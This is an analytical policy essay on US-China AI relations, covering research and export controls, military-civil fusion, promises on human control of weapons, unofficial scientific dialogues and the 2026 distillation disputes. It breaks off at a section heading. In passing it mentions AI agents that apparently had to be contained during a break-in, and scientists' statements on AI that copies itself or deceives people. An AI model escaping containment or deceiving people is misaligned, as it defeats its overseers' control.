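This rule does not cover most university research. Since 1985, American policy has left basic research unrestricted if the researchers intend to publish it and the government has not classified it. A Chinese doctoral student at an American university can work on a new training method without a licence, even if the Chinese army could use the method later. A separate rule forbids Americans to support Chinese military intelligence, even if they hand over nothing on a control list. That rule comes closest to the restriction in the proposal,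 because it depends on the purpose of the help.

Funding conditions reach further into basic research. Since 2011 Congress has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China unless it obtains special clearance. A 2022 law denies federal research grants to members of foreign talent programmes that the government considers harmful. The Pentagon also checks whether applicants for its basic research grants have ties to institutions it distrusts.

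The Treasury's investment rules combine two tests. Since January 2025 they have barred Americans from investing in Chinese AI that developers intend for military, intelligence or mass surveillance use, and in Chinese models trained with more than 10^25 operations, whatever their purpose. The size of a training run is somewhat harder to hide than a developer's intentions, which are easy to hide, so the second test catches developers who would pass the first by describing their work as civilian.

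### The science agreement as a working example

The US-China Science and Technology Agreement already provides a framework for government agencies to work together in less sensitive fields. President Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed it in January 1979, and the two governments renewed it about every five years. In the 1990s, for example, American and Chinese health researchers followed nearly 250,000 Chinese women and showed that folic acid supplements prevent serious birth defects. Both countries could use the result, and it had no military value.

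By 2023 many in Congress thought the agreement had helped China catch up. The Biden administration extended it twice, for six months each time, while it negotiated changes, then let it lapse in August 2024. On December 13, 2024 the two governments signed a new five-year version, backdated to August. It covers only basic research between government bodies, typically on subjects such as weather, earthquakes, oceans and public health. The State Department said the new agreement would not support the development of critical and emerging technologies, which include AI, advanced chips and quantum computing. The new text also added protections for researchers and stronger requirements for each side to share data.

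Republican critics objected that Biden had renewed the agreement in his last weeks in office, and the Trump administration has made little use of it since. In April 2025 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, barred institutions in China from its restricted databases of patient and genetic information, although data sharing had been one of the renewed agreement's selling points. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists tariffs, drug enforcement and two pandas for Atlanta's zoo among the results of the September summit, but no scientific project. The headline of China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026), published in July, shows that Chinese state media still regard research restrictions as a grievance.

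The agreement shows that Washington and Beijing can agree on a written boundary. But it is a weaker precedent for AI safety than it looks, because the negotiators left AI out and so never had to decide hard cases, such as whether a test for dangerous abilities is basic research or an emerging technology. To run a joint AI safety project under the agreement, an official would have to argue that testing a model does not help develop it, which is often untrue of elicitation. The incident channel and the AI dialogue are based on separate arrangements.

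### Why civilian and military work overlap

Frontier models are general-purpose. A model that summarises legal documents can also summarise intelligence reports, and one that repairs software can look for weaknesses in enemy software. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, for systems closely related to those the companies sell to the public. The Chinese military and its suppliers also seek commercial models. An American official told Reuters in June 2025 that their procurement records mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times.

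China deliberately links civilian and military work through a national strategy called military-civil fusion. The strategy encourages universities and private companies to work for the armed forces and lets the civilian economy use military technology. Xi Jinping has chaired a high-level commission on it since 2017. American officials often cite it as a reason to treat any Chinese partner as a possible route to the military.

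*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, tried to measure how far civilian and military AI work have merged in China. It examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024, and looked closely at the 338 organisations that had won more than one. State arms companies and military-linked universities were still the leading suppliers, but about three-quarters of the 338 were newer or private businesses outside the traditional arms industry. Many of those businesses would not have appeared on an American blacklist.

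The contracts show that private companies sell AI to the army, but not that every company does or that any company was forced to. Public notices also leave out secret purchases. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) that Americans often mistake the strategy's ambitions for its results. Chinese officials would have little need to keep urging companies to work with the army if all of them already did. Kania and Laskai's point is a reason to examine each partner's contracts, though a lack of military contracts today is weak evidence that the army won't buy the partner's product next year.

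Armies can use published research and open-weight models without collaborating with anyone. In 2015 four researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing published a method for training much deeper neural networks, and developers everywhere adopted it for recognising images. Doctors use later versions of it to read scans, and armies can use them to find tanks. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers, including some from the Chinese army's main research academy, had adapted Meta's open-weight Llama model to answer military questions. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no way to enforce it. Meta said that a single outdated model mattered little given how much China was spending on its own AI.

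American rules can prevent an American university from designing a guidance system with Beihang, and they can raise the price of computing power for everyone in China. But they cannot stop a general method or a downloadable model from reaching the Chinese military, however carefully Washington chooses its partners.

### How much joint research has a military link?

Several investigators have tried to count American research with Chinese military-linked institutions, mostly by searching the author lists and acknowledgements of published papers. For *CCP on the Quad* (2024), Republican staff of two House committees, including the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found more than 8,800 papers from about a decade that acknowledged Pentagon funding and had a Chinese co-author. More than 2,000 of them had a co-author from China's defence research and industrial system. Around the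 time of the report, Georgia Tech and the University of California, Berkeley moved to leave joint institutes in Shenzhen.

The Select Committee repeated the exercise in *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) for papers published between June 2023 and June 2025. It found about 1,400 with Pentagon funding and Chinese partners, and more than half involved organisations with defence ties. It linked the papers to over $2.5 billion in research awards. An award usually pays for many projects, so the Pentagon spent far less than that on work with China.

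Strider Technologies, a company that sells intelligence about such risks, counted joint papers regardless of who paid for them. It reported in 2025 that American institutions published nearly 2,500 scientific papers with Chinese military-affiliated institutes in 2024, down from a peak of more than 3,500 in 2019. These papers covered medicine and geology as well as computer science. Researchers in the two countries write tens of thousands of papers together each year, so those involving military-affiliated institutes are a small share.

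These counts show that the ties exist and that many survived several years of tighter rules. They are much weaker evidence of harm. None of the three headline totals separates AI research from other research. A co-author at the Harbin Institute of Technology would be counted whether they work on missiles or water treatment. Scientists also tend to thank every funder they have, so the Pentagon may have supported only the American half of a paper, or a different part of the American author's work. Since all the papers are public, the Chinese military could have read them without any collaboration.

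The committee's better argument is that collaborators gain knowledge that a paper leaves out. People who work together for two years learn which approaches failed and how to get difficult equipment or code to work. That knowledge can be worth more than the published result. But it passes in both directions, and nobody has measured who gains more. Abigail Coplin, who studies Chinese science at Vassar College, told the Associated Press that existing rules protected sensitive research, that the United States benefits from openness, and that further restrictions could drive talented people away.

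In 2025 the House passed a proposal, the SAFE Research Act, to deny federal science funding to researchers who had recently worked with institutions tied to foreign adversaries. Universities objected that it would punish ordinary scientific contacts, including some that predated the rule, and Congress left it out of that year's final defence law. A narrower test would suit the evidence better. Reviewers would consider what the joint project is about, whether the particular laboratory does military work, and whether the partners exchange more than they publish. This test would exclude a drone navigation project with a weapons laboratory but allow researchers to compare incident reports with a civilian laboratory. It would also require many more trained reviewers than checking names against a list.

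### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

The United States can restrict joint military work with China while both countries make matching promises about military AI. The best-documented example is from November 16, 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru. Both governments' summaries recorded the leaders' view that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and that military AI should be developed with care. Neither summary created an obligation under international law or provided for inspections.

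The Lima statement covers only the last step, the decision to launch. Before a leader makes that decision, computers may have detected the incoming missiles, estimated where they would land and ranked the possible replies. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the alarm was false. That judgement might have been harder to make if an AI system had checked the data and rated it highly reliable, even though people would still have controlled the launch. The Pentagon went further than the Lima statement in its 2022 nuclear review, promising to keep a human involved in all actions critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision.

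### The 2026 understanding on military decisions

The understanding that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit would cover far more, if it exists in the form he gave. In his CNBC interview, he spoke first of human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then in the same sentence of AI not acting autonomously in "major military actions", and later of not launching a "major military operation" without a human. These are three different promises, since the first would apply to a gun on a ship and the last perhaps only to the start of a campaign.

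No written statement released after the talks included the understanding. Udinmwen (2026) adds in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

| | Nuclear statement, 2024 | Military understanding, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that it exists | Matching written summaries from both governments | Bessent's account in a television interview |
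| What it covers | The decision to use nuclear weapons | "Any" military decision, or only "major" actions or operations |
| What it leaves open | Warning systems and advice to leaders | What counts as major, and what a human must do |
| Way to check compliance | None | None |

Taken literally, the broadest version would conflict with weapons that both countries already have or want. The US Navy's Phalanx gun can detect an incoming missile and fire at it without a person approving each shot, because a sailor could not react in time. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and officers can meet that standard by deciding when to switch the gun on. Since 2018, China has supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. For example, a weapon counts only if nobody can stop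 it once it has started. Both governments could therefore accept Bessent's sentence without changing what they do.

"Involved" is just as vague. It covers both a commander who studies a target for an hour and one who approves forty targets in ten minutes because the computer recommended them. Neither country could tell from outside which the other practised. A supervised drone and an autonomous one may look identical and differ only in a software setting that an operator can change during a battle.

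### Is nuclear use a special case?

A sceptic can accept the Lima statement and still expect nothing similar for other weapons. No leader gains much by letting a computer start a nuclear war, and every leader has a personal reason to keep that power, so the promise required little sacrifice. The decision to use nuclear weapons is also rare, and only a few people can make it.

Conventional war gives commanders strong reasons to hand decisions to machines. An enemy can jam the link between a drone and its pilot, and a drone that needs permission to fire is then useless. The United States has invested in large numbers of cheap autonomous drones partly to offset China's advantage in ships and missiles near Taiwan. A rule requiring human approval could weaken the United States more than China, particularly if American officers obeyed it and Chinese officers did not. Bessent said there was "nothing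 to do with competition" in the understanding, which is a fair description of the nuclear promise but hard to believe about drones.

Others, including CNAS, see nuclear weapons as only a starting point. Nuclear weapons are also hard to treat as a special case because nuclear and conventional uses of AI overlap. AI that finds submarines is conventional technology, but China might fear that it exposes the submarines carrying its nuclear missiles. An autonomous vessel that accidentally rams one of those submarines could cause a nuclear crisis even if no one had broken the Lima statement. The governments have a reason to discuss such accidents even if they could never agree to limit the weapons.

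Rules about visible behaviour may be more useful than promises about who makes a decision. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how their warships should act near each other, for example by not simulating attacks. Each captain could see whether the other complied, so the agreement needed no inspectors. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, in *AI and International Stability* (2021), proposed a similar agreement for autonomous ships and aircraft. The United States and China might agree on how far an uncrewed vessel should stay from a crewed one and how it should signal that nobody is aboard, without having to explain its software. Such a rule would not limit how the vessel behaved in a war, when the two sides would no longer keep their distance.

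The US and Chinese militaries may be getting a channel for this kind of discussion. According to Xinhua, they agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The announcement did not mention AI, but officers could use a working line to explain a drone that has strayed off course and to exchange published policies, definitions and signals. They should withhold how well a particular sensor works, what confuses it and when a system switches to autonomous control, because an opponent could use any of these details to defeat the weapon.

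## What do scientists and unofficial dialogues contribute?

American and Chinese scholars began meeting to discuss AI and national security in October 2019, more than four years before their governments held talks on AI. They kept meeting after the official talks lapsed in 2024. Scientists from the two countries also write papers together and sign joint statements about the dangers of AI. The results of these contacts are fairly easy to find, but it is much harder to tell whether any official used them.

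### Joint papers

Ordinary research is the largest form of contact. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese AI researchers work together more than those of any other pair of countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers. It was still first in 2022, the last year in the data, which leave out 2023 and 2024 because the figures were incomplete. Bucknall and colleagues used an existing dataset and counted a paper once for each foreign country among its authors' institutions, so a paper by American, British and Chinese researchers counts once for Britain and once for China.

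American researchers wrote a large majority of their AI safety papers without any foreign co-author, and China may rank first partly because it has so many AI researchers, so its rank doesn't show that the two research communities are close. The data also stop just as relations worsened, with the United States imposing its first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022, so they can't show whether joint safety research continued in the years that followed. Strider's count of joint papers with Chinese military-affiliated institutes fell by roughly 30 percent between 2019 and 2024, but it covers every science and only those institutes.

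### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The dialogue that began in 2019 brings together the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. It includes scholars, technical experts and former officials. Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, has led the American side. The foundation of Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, helps fund the dialogue. Several participants described their methods in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), the transcript of a public discussion.

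In the early rounds, each side wrote memos on how it thought AI systems could fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, said the memos weakened a common argument for cutting corners, which is that the other side doesn't understand the danger and will rush ahead anyway. Sheehan hopes official talks will reduce the same fear.

The two sides also worked through hypothetical crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote scenarios in which an AI-enabled weapon did something nobody intended, without specifying which country it belonged to. In later games, Americans and Chinese played on the same teams. Participants didn't have to discuss real military plans, but each side could learn from the other's scenarios what the other feared most.

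The main published result is a glossary, first released in August 2024, that gives American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. Dong Ting of Tsinghua said that when the participants discussed a phrase such as "meaningful human control", they also tried to work out why they understood it differently. By June 2026 the participants had held 14 rounds of dialogue and issued three reports on terminology, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). But Yaqi Li, a recent graduate, points out in *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026) that there is no mechanism for bringing the definitions into the work of NIST, the American standards agency.

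### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) involve leading computer scientists. Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua started the series in October 2023, and the Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit, organises it. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on red lines that AI should not cross, such as copying itself autonomously. In Venice later that year, they urged preparation for AI emergencies, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. A meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 dealt with AI systems that deceive people.

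The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, produced much more detailed demands. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) ("Prevent AI-driven attacks from causing large-scale harm to society") prints the full statement. The signatories predicted that within a year, groups with very few resources would gain some of the hacking abilities of states. They asked governments and developers to agree on thresholds above which a model must be tested before release, and to write these into a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They also wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would make it harder to build a pathogen that an AI model had helped to design.

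Two months later the Trump administration issued its order on examining powerful models before release, but it made the examinations voluntary, which the scientists had said was not enough. Anthropic had announced Mythos ten days before the London meeting, so officials had a strong reason to act even if none of them had read the statement.

Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares IDAIS with the Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists met from 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. The article credits Pugwash with contributing to several arms control treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. That is a reason not to dismiss IDAIS after three years. But unlike the Pugwash scientists, scientists today have to persuade AI companies as well as governments.

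### The Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report

Singapore's government convened AI scientists in April 2025 and again in May 2026 to agree on priorities for safety research. The meetings led to *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann et al., 2025) and *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026).

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries represented | 11 | 13 |
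| Members of the steering group | 8, of whom 2 work at Chinese institutions | 14, of whom 5 work at Chinese institutions |
| Large Chinese AI companies among the contributors | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei |
| US federal agencies among the contributors | None | None |
| What counts as an "area of mutual interest" | Work that developers would gain by sharing widely | Work on which developers can collaborate with little risk |
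| Examples | Certain verification methods, risk-management standards and evaluations | The same |

The advice on where rivals can cooperate therefore hardly changed, although AI changed a great deal. The 2026 document is more direct about who should act, saying that the leaders of the main AI powers have an interest in agreeing to share information and research. Its summary also adds an exclusion for areas of "sensitive intellectual property".

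The change in participants matters more. The Chinese companies that joined in 2026 could apply the recommendations to their own models, and their absence in 2025 was an obvious weakness. But DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, which make some of the strongest open-weight models, are still missing. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under China's industry ministry, also joined. Contributors to both documents spoke only for themselves, so neither the ministry nor the companies endorsed the text. Part of the 2026 document describes how developers already manage the risks of AI agents, but that is evidence that companies influenced the scientists, not that scientists changed what companies do.

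Governments have a more formal role in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chairs. Countries at a 2023 summit in Bletchley Park, England, asked for the series. For this edition, 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, each nominated someone to an advisory panel. The experts had full control over the content, so nominating a panel member did not commit a government to the findings. Zeng Yi, who has advised the UN, is one of the report's many contributors. The American government declined to back this edition after supporting the previous one, as Bengio confirmed to Time magazine.

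The International AI Safety Report summarises evidence and doesn't recommend policies, so governments have little to adopt directly. Its influence is easier to see among scholars. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, for example, cites it when naming AI-enabled hacking and biological misuse as the two dangers that most need attention from China and the United States.

### Do research ties last when official ties fail?

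Li argues that research cooperation on AI governance grew stronger while official cooperation collapsed. Private foundations pay for much of it, and universities can organise it without a diplomatic agreement. Cooperation on climate change, by contrast, depended on national leaders and shrank when Trump withdrew his support.

The record of meetings supports Li. Between the official talks of May 2024 and September 2026, IDAIS met three times, the scientists met twice in Singapore, and the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue held at least three rounds. But dialogues can continue without achieving much. Xiao said in 2025 that tension between the two countries had made the group's progress difficult and somewhat limited, and that new sanctions made dialogue harder. Dong recalled that when substantive discussion was becoming more difficult, the two sides could still work together on terminology.

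The same people also attend many of the meetings. The 2026 Singapore steering committee included all four founders of IDAIS and Meserole, who now heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. These relationships help the contacts continue, and Meserole's new job gives him direct access to American developers. But when the same scientists sign several statements, those statements are weaker evidence of a wide consensus than their number suggests.

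### Do policymakers listen?

Li also makes the case against these dialogues. American participants mostly depend on philanthropies that care about AI safety, while the experts who brief Congress tend to work at think tanks concerned with competition and security. The two groups rarely mix. Chinese participants are closer to power. Zhou Bowen, for instance, helps steer the Singapore meetings and leads China's standards group on AI safety. These roles give Zhou an unusually good chance to turn scientific advice into rules, but they also make Americans wonder whether their Chinese counterparts speak for themselves or for the state.

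The Geneva meeting of May 2024 supports the sceptics. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, called it "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" in *From Geneva* (Brookings, 2026). The two governments arrived with different ideas of the agenda. By then, American and Chinese experts, some of whom had served in government, had spent four and a half years learning how to discuss AI with each other, but officials apparently made little use of that experience.

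R. David Edelman, a former White House official who takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, replies that unofficial groups should offer ideas and leave policy to governments. Serving officials don't have time to give every question a hundred hours of discussion or a fifty-page study. They can also disown an unofficial proposal if it proves unpopular, which makes it safer to explore. Unofficial groups can also discuss subjects that would endanger the official safety talks. For example, former officials and experts discussed semiconductors in Beijing in October 2025 before issuing the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025).

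Edelman's defence is reasonable, but it depends on someone in government wanting the ideas. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Kyle Chan, Hass's colleague at Brookings, said in October 2026 that official talks matter because they show approval from the top in Beijing. Without that approval, Chinese scholars can prepare a proposal but can't make their government consider it.

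### Did the scholars shape the nuclear statement?

Participants in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue often point to the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as evidence of the dialogue's influence. They had agreed among themselves that humans should control the decision to launch, and Kahl said that Biden and Xi later "endorsed this principle". Forrest went further and credited the glossary, which came out eleven weeks before the two leaders met in Lima.

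The idea may instead have passed from government to the unofficial dialogue. The Pentagon had already promised human control in its 2022 nuclear review, when Kahl was its head of policy, and he took over the American delegation after leaving that job. The two governments were also considering the subject well before the glossary appeared. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) discussed reports that AI in nuclear command might come up when Biden and Xi met in California, a year before Lima.

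The dialogue could have had more effect in China, which, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024), had never made such a statement before Lima. Chinese participants might have told their government that Americans would welcome the promise and that China would give up little by making it. But MacCarthy and Schonander, who think each country already favoured the policy, write that the governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Neither Kahl nor Forrest cited a draft, a memo or an official's recollection that connects the dialogue to the statement. The dialogue may well have made agreement easier, but the public evidence doesn't show that it caused the agreement.

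### Did they shape the incident channel?

The origin of the incident channel is no easier to trace. In an essay written before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Xiao proposed stronger communication between the two countries about major AI incidents. The scientists in London had called in April for arrangements among leading AI countries to share information about cyber threats. The two governments agreed to set up the channel four months after the visit.

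But the agreement's resemblance to Xiao's essay is weak evidence that the essay influenced it. The Center for American Progress had also called for an "AI red phone", and the break-ins of July 2026 gave officials an obvious reason to want one.

Ideas are much easier to trace between unofficial documents than into official ones, because scholars cite their sources, as the Singapore documents do when they draw on Bucknall and colleagues. Official communiqués have no footnotes, and a government that values deniability won't disclose where it found an idea. The lack of attribution is therefore only weak evidence that the scholars had no influence.

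Li's proposals would make the unofficial dialogues' influence easier to see. One is to appoint liaisons between the dialogues and both NIST and TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee. If either organisation then adopted a definition from the Brookings-Tsinghua glossary, anyone could compare the two texts.

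## Does decoupling crowd out safety dialogue?

Scholars and scientists kept meeting while official talks lapsed, so some contact can survive a bad political period. Critics of American restrictions still fear that decoupling will crowd out dialogue about AI risks. A government might suspend talks in retaliation, or legal risk might scare off researchers and companies. Institutions might exclude the other side, and politicians might come to treat any contact as disloyal.

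### Talks as a target for retaliation

Governments do suspend talks on shared dangers because of disputes about something else. Several disputes of the past twelve years show when this happens.

| Date | Dispute | What happened to talks |
|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking companies | China suspended a working group on cybersecurity |
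| August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan | China suspended climate talks until November and cancelled three military dialogues |
| October 2022 | The United States imposed its first broad controls on AI chips | China agreed to resume climate talks five weeks later |
| February 2023 | A Chinese balloon crossed the United States | Washington postponed its secretary of state's visit to Beijing until June |
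| May 2024 | Biden raised tariffs on Chinese electric cars and chips | The Geneva AI talks went ahead on the same day |
| July 2024 | The United States sold arms to Taiwan | China suspended arms control consultations after a single round |
| September 2026 | American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation | The new AI dialogue met twelve days later |

China has recently suspended talks twice, both times over Taiwan. Chip controls and tariffs did not stop talks. When the United States widened its trade blacklist in September 2025, China responded with export controls on rare earths, which hurt American manufacturers more than a cancelled meeting would have. A crisis over Taiwan may therefore threaten an AI dialogue more than another chip rule would.

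The 2014 case doesn't fit this pattern, and it is the closest to the present dispute because it also concerned theft from American companies. China walked out of the working group as soon as prosecutors announced the indictments. The following year the Obama administration prepared sanctions over commercial hacking, and American pressure helped produce a September 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi that neither government would conduct or support such hacking. The distillation charges of 2026 named companies, not Chinese officials, and came without penalties, so they were a milder test of dialogue than the 2014 indictments.

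### The accusations of 2026

NSA, CISA and the FBI made the fullest American case against Chinese distillation in their September 8 advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of making millions of requests to American models, often through a grey market of resellers that hid where the requests came from. They call distillation the "critical core" of how these companies build AI.

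Some of the details can't be right. The advisory says that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. The list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, eight months after DeepSeek released R1. Later updates to DeepSeek's models may explain part of the discrepancy. The error doesn't clear DeepSeek, but it makes the charges easier for China to dismiss.

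The agencies advise American companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. That defence could interfere with safety work, because outside testers also send models many systematic questions. A Chinese laboratory testing an American model for dangerous abilities could look like a distiller and unknowingly receive altered answers.

China's commerce ministry replied the next day that distillation was a normal technique and that some American companies had distilled Chinese models. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies, but said in the same statement that China was willing to hold constructive discussions on AI. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning was milder, saying that both countries should strengthen cooperation,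 according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). Beijing thus tied its threat to future penalties and did not extend it to the dialogue.

China had made its own accusation in July, when its National Vulnerability Database, which is affiliated with the industry ministry, issued a warning about a "security backdoor" in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The warning said the tool could send users' locations and identifying details to Anthropic without their consent, according to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026). Alibaba had already told its employees to stop using Claude Code from July 10.

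The News International's *Why China issued a ‘backdoor’ security warning about Anthropic’s Claude Code* (2026) describes the disputed features as designed to identify users linked to China. Hale's *China warns users of alleged 'security backdoor vulnerabilities' in Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic defended them as a security necessity. The two descriptions are compatible, because Anthropic bars customers in China and can enforce the ban only by identifying its users and their locations. According to the database, users could also keep the tool by upgrading to a version without the disputed code.

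On November 20, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party compare these models to telephone equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress set aside $5 billion to replace. They consider a model harder to remove than equipment, because companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the 12 recommendations include an American open-weight programme, systematic tests of Chinese models and a ban on using them in federal contract work.

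The chairmen also warn that anyone can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. That would be a natural subject for a safety dialogue, but none of the five headings in their recommendations mentions talks with China. They would deal with the danger by keeping Chinese models out. This would protect American companies that might have used the models, but not companies attacked by criminals who use them.

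A complete separation could cut off access to Chinese models that help in security incidents. Xiao writes that an open-weight model from Z.ai helped contain OpenAI's agents during the July break-in at Hugging Face. Z.ai is both blacklisted and among the six accused companies.

### Legal risk and cautious lawyers

A university that breaks export or sanctions law can lose far more than it would gain from one joint project, so its lawyers have reason to forbid more than the law does. Scientific organisations have done this at least three times:

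- In 2013 a NASA centre refused to register Chinese scientists for a conference on distant planets, citing the law against bilateral work with China. Some American astronomers withdrew in protest. NASA reversed the decision after the law's author, Representative Frank Wolf, said that it did not apply to such conferences.
- In May 2019 the IEEE, a large engineering society, stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers after the company joined the Entity List. It let them back within days, once the Commerce Department had clarified the rules.
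- In March 2026 NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, told authors that it couldn't accept papers from sanctioned institutions and linked to a government search tool that covers many Chinese companies. Chinese scientific organisations objected and threatened a boycott. The organisers then apologised, said that the tool covered far more institutions than the law required them to exclude, and narrowed the rule.

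In each case the organisers changed course because people could see the restriction and complain, which they can't do when a professor quietly decides not to answer an email from Beijing.

Surveys and publication records give some idea of this hidden effect. The sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 American-based researchers of Chinese descent in 2021 and 2022. This was near the end of the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against economic espionage that also led to charges against academics for hiding Chinese ties. About 42 percent said they were afraid to conduct research, though the true share may be lower because respondents chose to take part. The economist Ruixue Jia and colleagues found that, after the government began investigating medical researchers' foreign ties in 2018, scientists who had worked with Chinese partners became less productive than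 those with partners elsewhere. Neither study covers AI safety, but AI researchers who depend on federal grants face similar risks.

*Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal money. The House Select Committee on the CCP puts the number of collaborations that ended at more than 80 in its October 19 press release, *Moolenaar* (2026). Some of them may have carried military risks. These figures are evidence that funding threats end collaborations, but they don't show how many of the collaborations involved AI, so they aren't evidence that the threats have reduced safety research.

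### Bills to restrict research ties

Congress has so far not passed the broadest limits, such as the SAFE Research Act, which it dropped in 2025. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, its chair, Representative John Moolenaar, who sponsored the act, presented it as a limit on work with China's military and intelligence services. University of Washington's *FY26 NDAA Conference Bill Is Released* (2025) describes a much wider measure, which covered collaboration with "foreign adversaries" and had a five-year look-back period.

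More than 750 scholars signed a letter against the act, according to Asian American Scholar Forum's *Victory for American Research* (2025). According to AAMC's *House Passes NDAA Conference Agreement*, medical colleges and 17 other higher-education organisations also objected, and the House approved the final defence bill without the act by 312 to 112.

Congress kept a narrower rule. It restricts Pentagon funding for basic research if a researcher receives support from a foreign institution on a Pentagon list, according to AAU's *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement*. The next year's defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would extend this limit again.

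Republican Senator Josh Hawley proposed cutting nearly all AI ties with China in January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1. His bill would forbid researchers to knowingly work on AI with Chinese "entities of concern" or give them related research, and would make some violations crimes, according to PolicyRisk's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025). Depending on which institutions counted as entities of concern, an American could face prosecution for helping a Chinese laboratory test a model's safeguards. In his office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025), Hawley argued that every dollar and piece of data that reaches Chinese AI "will ultimately be used against the United States". The bill went to the Judiciary Committee the day he introduced it, and WTFVote's *Decoupling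 America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) lists no later action. It will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

Restrictions on chips have attracted more support. In July 2026, three bills to limit China's access to AI chips and the machines that make them were expected to be added to the Senate's defence bill, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Lawmakers can therefore decouple in hardware without banning the conversations and joint papers that safety dialogue depends on.

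### Keeping the other side out

The United States did not invite China when it gathered national AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. China did not set up its own counterpart until three months later, so the lack of an invitation is weaker evidence of crowding out than it seems. The members dropped "safety" from the group's name in December 2025, as China Focus notes, and now call it a network for measurement, evaluation and science. A Chinese delegation might have found less to discuss there than the original name suggested.

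Project Glasswing is a clearer case of exclusion on security grounds. In April 2026 Anthropic gave organisations such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation access to its Mythos model so that they could repair flaws in widely used software before attackers found them. It named no Chinese partner. Chinese banks and utilities still benefit when the project repairs open-source software that they use, but they get no such help with Chinese-made products.

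Anthropic had good reason to keep Mythos from Chinese organisations, but it could still warn them about particular flaws in their products. The incident channel would benefit from the same distinction between sharing a model and sharing a warning, since a Chinese utility can act on a warning about an American model without having access to the model.

### When contact looks disloyal

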